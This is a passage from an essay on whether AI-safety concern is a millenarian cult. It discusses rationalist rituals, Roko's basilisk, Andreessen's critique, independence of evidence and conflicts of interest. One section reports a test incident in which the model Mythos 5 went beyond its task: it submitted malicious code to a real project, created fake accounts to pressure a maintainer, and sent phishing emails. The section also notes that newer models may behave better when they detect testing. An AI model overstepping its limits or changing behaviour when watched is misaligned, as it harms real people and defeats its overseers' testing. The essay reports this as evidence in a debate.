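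Later scholars loosened Cohn's definition. *Millenarianism, millennialism, chiliasm, and millenarism*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, says that Catherine Wessinger's influential version includes secular cases, such as UFO movements that expect extraterrestrials to intervene. Kurzweil's hopes would qualify under it, and Yudkowsky's warnings might, if a catastrophe with no salvation counts. So would many other beliefs. *Hazards of studying secular apocalyptic thought* cautions that the whole concept has grown so broad that it risks becoming "a largely empty one".

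Warnings about nuclear war can also sound religious. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers told the public that humanity could choose between "a new Paradise" and "the risk of universal death". Their manifesto is collective, earthly, urgent and total, and it offers the salvation that Yudkowsky's warnings mostly lack. Some warnings about climate change have the same form. A critic can reply that hydrogen bombs already existed in 1955, whereas superintelligence does not exist now. That difference matters to the evidence for the danger, but it does not change how religious the warning sounds.

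### Hughes on millennial bias

In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes asks whether millennial thinking makes people misjudge real dangers. He defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and he finds the same impulse in fascism and revolutionary socialism. This was criticism from an insider, since Hughes was a leading transhumanist and his chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom co-edited.

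Hughes thinks the pattern can push people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and can also make them fatalistic. Cannon summarises the errors Hughes warned against as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and "exclusive messianism", the belief that a chosen few will save everyone. Hughes hoped that knowing these biases would help people separate sound risk assessment from what he called its "psycho-cultural baggage", but he did not want them to stop worrying about catastrophe.

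Hughes put Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, in the messianic category. It was then a small group that hoped to build a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from hostile ones, a hope Hughes later called "a form of magical thinking". The messianic label fitted the institute better in 2008 than it does now. MIRI has since given up on building such a machine and campaigns for an international halt, which only governments could bring about. It is still fair to suspect MIRI of apocalyptic pessimism. Fatalism is easier to find among enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, who argues that progress in computing has continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions.

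*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay from the effective altruists' own forum, suggests that implicit religious narratives led Toby Ord to overrate the risk from AI compared with climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. A familiar story about the end of the world might have raised his figure for AI. That possibility is a reason to look for mistakes, but showing that the story did raise the figure would require finding a step in his reasoning that depends on it. People who find low estimates comforting should also check their own reasoning.

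### The Secular Solstice

By 2012 somebody had added a defence of the Singularity's believers to Wikipedia. The editor conceded some similarities to the Rapture but listed crucial differences, including "no religious trappings" and "no revenge against non-believers". Both differences were already questionable, because rationalists had held their first Secular Solstice the previous winter and LessWrong users had argued in 2010 about an AI that would take such revenge.

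Raymond Arnold, a web developer raised partly as a Catholic, started the Secular Solstice with 19 friends in a New York apartment. By 2025 there were versions in several countries. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes the one in Berkeley on 6 December 2025, where nearly 500 people filled a music venue for a live band and a 28-person choir. The programme followed what participants call "the Solstice arc", from light to dark and back, and the chandeliers dimmed as the songs and speeches grew more sombre. At the darkest point Arnold told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it", and said this might be the last Solstice. Later the AI safety researcher Robert Miles read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of nuclear war, with AI in place of the bomb. The evening ended with a song in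 which humans leave a dying sun.

Organisers and participants often use religious language themselves. Arnold has called his role that of a "village priest", and one LessWrong user described the Solstice as the most "Church Service shaped thing" they had seen outside a church. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes that the evening offered everything religions have traditionally offered, including fellowship, ritual and a shared story about humanity's place in the universe. This observation is fair and is the strongest part of the religious comparison.

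Taking part in the Solstice did not seem to require pessimism about AI. Anna Tchetchetkine, who co-directs the choir and finds the event "sacred", told the reporter she was "not as doomy as Ray". Arnold himself wrote afterwards that it would not be healthy to make such pessimism the point of every Solstice, and he consulted feedback data on how people had taken it. Some Solstices are openly against religion. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes one in New York in 2018, where the organisers put out candles to represent the end of superstitions and invited the audience to meditate on death and the non-existence of God. A commenter on *General thoughts on Secular Solstice* calls rejecting faith an "unofficial litmus test" for full membership of the rationalist community.

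### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko asked whether a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. According to the argument, such an AI would want people today to hurry, because the earlier it exists, the more good it can do. It cannot send a threat back in time, but people today can try to predict what it will do. If they predict that it will punish those who did nothing, some of them will help, so the AI has a reason to be the kind that punishes. If someone is long dead, it could punish a simulated copy of them. Only people who have heard the argument can react to it, so only they are in danger. The idea is therefore called Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a glance.

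The argument resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned that if God exists with any probability *p* above zero, then *p* times an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice that believing requires. In Roko's version, a person should help whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the harm of the punishment and *c* is the sacrifice that helping requires, and *L* can be as large as one likes. One objection to both arguments is that it is just as easy to imagine a god who punishes people for betting on him, or an AI that punishes everyone who helped build it, and neither argument shows that these are less likely. The basilisk is also weak because once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it have existed sooner, and if people ignore such threats, there was never any point in making them.

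Yudkowsky deleted the post about Roko's basilisk and banned the subject for about five years. *Don't Read This Post* (Singler, 2016) quotes his comment at the time that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he hoped the ideas in it were false. The ban made the basilisk famous and left the impression that rationalists believed in it, though most did not. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, about 72% of those who answered thought the argument was wrong, 5% thought it was correct, and 23% thought it was correct but did not apply to them. About one in five reported having felt some anxiety about it, and more than half of those said they worried about everything.

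Epstein calls the basilisk "AI hell" and says it includes a need to convert every nonbeliever. The comparison with hell is apt, but he is wrong about conversion. Telling people about the basilisk puts them at risk, so a sincere believer would keep quiet, and Yudkowsky responded by suppressing the idea. Singler more carefully points to a tension in a community that derides religion but returned to religious ideas. Her description is true of the people who were frightened, whatever the majority thought.

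### One religion or several beliefs

The word "TESCREAL" implies that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs probably holds the others. Brennan calls this idea the "TESCREAL bungle". Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to upgrade the human body or settle space, and only a minority of transhumanists in the 2000s expected a Singularity by 2050. Brennan also told Religion News Service that it is dishonest to group Andreessen with the rationalists. In Brennan's view, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

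Torres can answer that members of a religion also disagree, and compares the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to a family dispute. Brennan concedes part of this, since both camps think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," Brennan said. But people can share assumptions without sharing a religion. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, for example. Brennan regularly goes to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, and few congregations could survive that kind of disagreement.

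Torres also believes that attempts to build the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction. If expecting human extinction were enough to make a belief religious, Torres's belief would be religious too.

### Forecasts and failed dates

Rationalists often point out that they put dates and probabilities on their forecasts and revise them. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but it never built such an AI. As a teenager Yudkowsky had wanted to create a superintelligence as fast as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good. He revised that belief in the early 2000s, when he came to think a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and he later wrote a series of essays about his mistake. He now mostly declines to give dates, which makes his view harder to test.

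"AI 2027" came out in April 2025, and its dates have since been revised in public. That November its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. In December his team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In spring 2026, after faster progress, the team moved its dates earlier again.

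Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, places AI doomers alongside a long list of dates predicted for the apocalypse. Religious groups have revised such dates. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844, recalculated when he did not, and settled on 22 October. When that day also passed, some of them decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven, and their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The revisions to the "AI 2027" forecast look different, because its authors made them before the predicted date arrived, explained them with data that others could check, and moved the date both earlier and later. This is good evidence that they treat the timing as an empirical question, but much weaker evidence that they treat the danger itself that way, since a person can move a date many times without doubting that the event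 will come.

### Religious language among accelerationists

Accelerationists also call their opponents religious. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate. He had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson.

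Accelerationists have a creed too. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe". An early website for effective accelerationism, the movement's most radical branch, declared "no affinity for biological humans". Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds the same religious scheme among accelerationists and AI safety advocates. Both groups expect a climax of history, but safety advocates dread it, while accelerationists are impatient for it and describe it in terms of thermodynamics.

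Most critics compare AI safety advocates to religious believers, but the investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, gave them a part in the prophecies of his own religion. In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would win power by frightening people about technological catastrophe and offering them safety under a world government. According to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Thiel had earlier given more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's institute. The supernatural element that Cohn required is easier to find in Thiel's lectures than in anything Yudkowsky has written about AI.

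## Whether the accusation counts against the warnings about AI

Andreessen gave the fullest argument that lawmakers should ignore the warnings because a cult is behind them. His June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", reaches that conclusion in five steps:

1. The warnings are unscientific. The people who make them don't offer a testable hypothesis, say what would refute it, or explain how anyone would know that danger was close.
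2. The remedies are extreme, and run from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres.
3. When a position is this unscientific and extreme, it is fair to question its supporters' motives, which Andreessen says he would not normally do.
4. Those motives are suspect. Some people who build AI play up its dangers to make their own work sound important, some researchers "are paid to be doomers", and others have joined a millenarian cult.
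5. A cult's extreme beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society".

Andreessen also argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control. He says it has no goals because it did not evolve by fighting for survival, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. If he is right, the warnings are wrong whether or not a cult is behind them.

Within a week of Andreessen's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that it was "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and gave the example of Chernobyl, whose builders did not want a meltdown. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published by Point Nine, a venture capital firm like Andreessen's, complained that he psychoanalysed worried people instead of answering them. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay page by page, sees no plausible way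 for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question. He also pointed out that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite patience and compassion, then insists a few pages later that AI is only code.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a newsletter on AI, called the essay's arguments "bizarrely poor" in *The Dial of Progress*. He accused Andreessen and others of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that opponents are wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. Mowshowitz suggested that Andreessen thinks the public can only choose more or less progress as a whole, so any talk of AI risk leads to less. Mowshowitz was also explaining why an opponent argues badly, but he offered his theory as a guess and asked to be corrected.

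### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the "Baptists and bootleggers" model in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the bans too, because they made money while legal sellers were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the law, and the two groups didn't have to meet for this to work.

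In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them larger than before. Fortune (2023) agreed that the same large banks still dominated Wall Street, but pointed out that the latest banking crisis had started among regional banks.

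The bootleggers-and-Baptists model is a good reason to ask who would gain from each clause of an AI bill, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous. Alcohol killed people regardless of who profited from banning it, and Andreessen says that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

Andreessen also stretches the model by counting anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. Toxicologists are paid too, so a test like this could disqualify the experts on almost any hazard. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Andreessen would fail a similar test himself, since TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September 2026 alarm, fits the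 bootlegger role badly. According to Duncan, he left Anthropic two months before his equity vested and gave it up, which is good evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right.

### Which predictions can be tested

Andreessen's complaint about testability is fair when applied to one version of the warning. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, and Yudkowsky has long argued that a dangerous AI might behave well while it was still weak. Someone who believes this can make the mistake of dismissing good behaviour while treating bad behaviour as proof. Before a test, a person's estimate of a danger should equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a good result wouldn't change the estimate, a bad result shouldn't either. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected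 Evidence".

Other parts of the warning are easier to check. AI safety advocates predicted that capable systems would work around restrictions and deceive people in their way, without being told to. Andreessen accepted a similar test in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. When asked what would change his mind, he said it would be an AI that started to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do".

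In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a result close to that. It was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", and here the testers had left internet access on and turned off some safeguards. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model had gone beyond the test and taken actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The Record reported that it also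 sent phishing emails to real developers.

A possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

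This finding undermines another of Andreessen's arguments. He told Stratechery that doomers imagine an AI brilliant enough to conquer the world but incapable of moral reasoning, and that anyone can disprove this by arguing about morality with a chatbot. But Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and attack anyway, so an AI that argues well about morality won't necessarily behave well.

A second set of results is more encouraging. Anthropic had found four incidents in its cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a partner had connected it to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Its newer models also did harm less often in simulations. Andreessen would expect this, since he thinks engineers find and fix a technology's faults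 one at a time. However, AISI found that newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason.

These results don't show that AI will kill everyone. Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task, and there is no sign that it sought power for its own sake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. People who expect extinction and people who think of AI as ordinary software with poor security would both have predicted incidents like this one, so it does little to settle which of them is right. It does show that people can check some of what the warnings predict.

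### Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME

The airstrikes mentioned in Andreessen's essay come from an article that Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the largest computing clusters, track sales of the chips used in them, and be willing to destroy by airstrike any cluster built by a country outside the agreement. In the passage that Gyges reproduces, Yudkowsky said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

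Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear first strike. He replied on Twitter that he had not proposed one and would have said so plainly if he had. He meant that states should enforce the ban with conventional weapons, even against a country that could retaliate with nuclear ones. Israel set a precedent for conventional strikes in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared that Iraq would build a bomb. The UN Security Council condemned the attack.

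The proposal is still extreme, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears could reject it because it might start a war. But its extremity is poor evidence about AI, because one has to judge the danger before judging the proposal. A small risk of war might be worth taking to stop unrestricted AI development if it would kill everyone, but otherwise the proposal is terrible. Andreessen also treats Yudkowsky as typical. Jacobs disputed this, calling Yudkowsky "about as out-there as you can get". Amodei, for instance, has asked companies to slow down, which requires no military force.

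### When the origin of a belief matters

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results, regardless of how he had thought of it. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky's arguments about AI can likewise be examined on their merits, even if he developed them in a cult.

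However, few people have the time or training to examine such arguments, so most people rely on experts. It then matters a great deal how the experts reached their views, especially whether they did so independently.

Suppose someone thinks the odds that a dam is unsafe are 1 to 100. Ten engineers then say it is unsafe, and each is reliable enough that their word alone should double the odds. If all ten inspected the dam independently, the odds double ten times:

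1/100 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/100

That is a probability of 1,024/1,124, or about 91%. If one engineer inspected the dam and the other nine are repeating what that engineer said, the odds double only once, to 2 to 100, and the probability is about 2%. There are many possibilities in between:

| Independent inspections behind the ten reports | Odds that the dam is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 100 | 2% |
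| 3 | 8 to 100 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 100 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 100 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 100 | 91% |

Even in the worst case, the nine copied reports are not evidence that the dam is safe. They just add nothing.

The cult charge can therefore weaken the warnings if it shows that many of the people giving them rely on one source. Gyges has some good evidence for this. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in September and, as Duncan reports, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. He used to work at Yudkowsky's institute. Because of these links, Yudkowsky,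 Altman, Hassabis and Hubinger are not four independent witnesses.

But people who heard the argument from Yudkowsky still count as more than one opinion, because someone who spends years building AI systems and still finds it convincing has done some checking. The worry is also older than the rationalist community. Andreessen's own essay links to an article about "the original AI doomer", the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died 15 years before Yudkowsky was born.

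The critics are not independent of one another either. Johnston traced much of the September backlash to accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House, so the same argument from a dozen of them was weaker evidence than it would have been from a dozen independent critics.

### Concern beyond the network

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center has received money from EA donors, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, also signed. Their signatures are more informative because both made their careers in universities, outside the Berkeley rationalist community. Hinton said he had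 changed his mind after seeing what recent language models could do.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories backed a call to pace the development of AI. They know the systems better than almost anyone outside those companies, and many would lose money if their employers grew more slowly. But they work at the same few companies and read the same forums, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent judgments would be.

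Surveys of researchers reach people with fewer ties to the community. In the largest, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and Grace belongs to the rationalist community, so both the sample and the framing of the questions could be biased. In a smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. This idea is basic to rationalist thinking about AI,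 so most of these people probably didn't get their concern from the Sequences.

Andreessen warned against trusting experts on such questions. He said that nuclear physicists had been very good at physics and "catastrophically bad" at predicting its effects on society. This is a sensible caution about an AI researcher's forecasts of politics or jobs, but whether people can control AI systems is at least partly a technical question. When his interviewer asked whether the same caution applied to him, he answered that he was "not the doomsayer". But he had made his own prediction about society earlier in the interview, when he said that AI might be the most beneficial technology since something like fire.

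In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because most of the people polled have never studied the matter and they may have been reacting to the same week of headlines. But the result matters politically, because an elected government has to answer to these people and can hardly dismiss them as members of a cult. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruists.

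Someone can believe the accusation and still take the warnings seriously. In September 2026 a senior OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" was asked why people in the industry so rarely engage with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In his answer, which Gyges reproduces, roon said the two men were "so deep in their sex cult" that they did not realise how hard they had made it to take them seriously. He then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said that he took him quite seriously, though he had to suppress an "immune reaction" to do it. Gyges thinks this pair of opinions is extremely common. The two opinions are consistent, and "immune reaction" describes well how a word like "cult" can put people off an argument without giving them a reason to reject it.

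### Conflicts of interest

A complaint about conflicts of interest remains, whether or not the community is a cult. Duncan writes that alumni of the rationalist community work at the AI companies, the safety institutes that test their models and the philanthropic organisations that pay for much of the research. He calls them "a social scene" of overlapping friendships, funding and romantic relationships, but does not claim that they are conspiring. A tester might go easy on a friend's model, or might exaggerate a danger that everyone in their social circle already believes in, especially if funders reward alarming results.

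The best-documented example is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, announced in 2017 by Open Philanthropy, which distributes Dustin Moskovitz's money. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its website that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for telling outsiders about the conflict, but removing it would have required somebody else to make the decision.

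In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known the rationalists for nearly 20 years, worries more about shared ideas than shared houses. He credits his friends among them with integrity "equaling or exceeding my own", but he describes an "EA formation" that extends through philanthropy, safety research, AI governance and parts of the industry, and wants checks and balances on its growing power. He thinks its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, by saying 60% instead of 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself. If he is right, honest people who have never discussed a case can still make the same mistake about it, as ten engineers would if they had all learned from a faulty textbook. Correcting that would take evaluators who were trained elsewhere and start from different assumptions, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not help.

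Much of the overlap has an innocent explanation. For years few people wanted to work on catastrophic risks from AI, so the first testers and funders had to come from that small group. This explanation is weaker now that governments and large companies can afford to recruit more widely. The Mythos 5 case is some evidence against the fear that testers protect their friends, because AISI published a report that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. It does not address the opposite fear, that testers are too ready to find danger. Sceptics could check for that by rerunning the tests, if AISI and Anthropic gave them access to the transcripts and the model.
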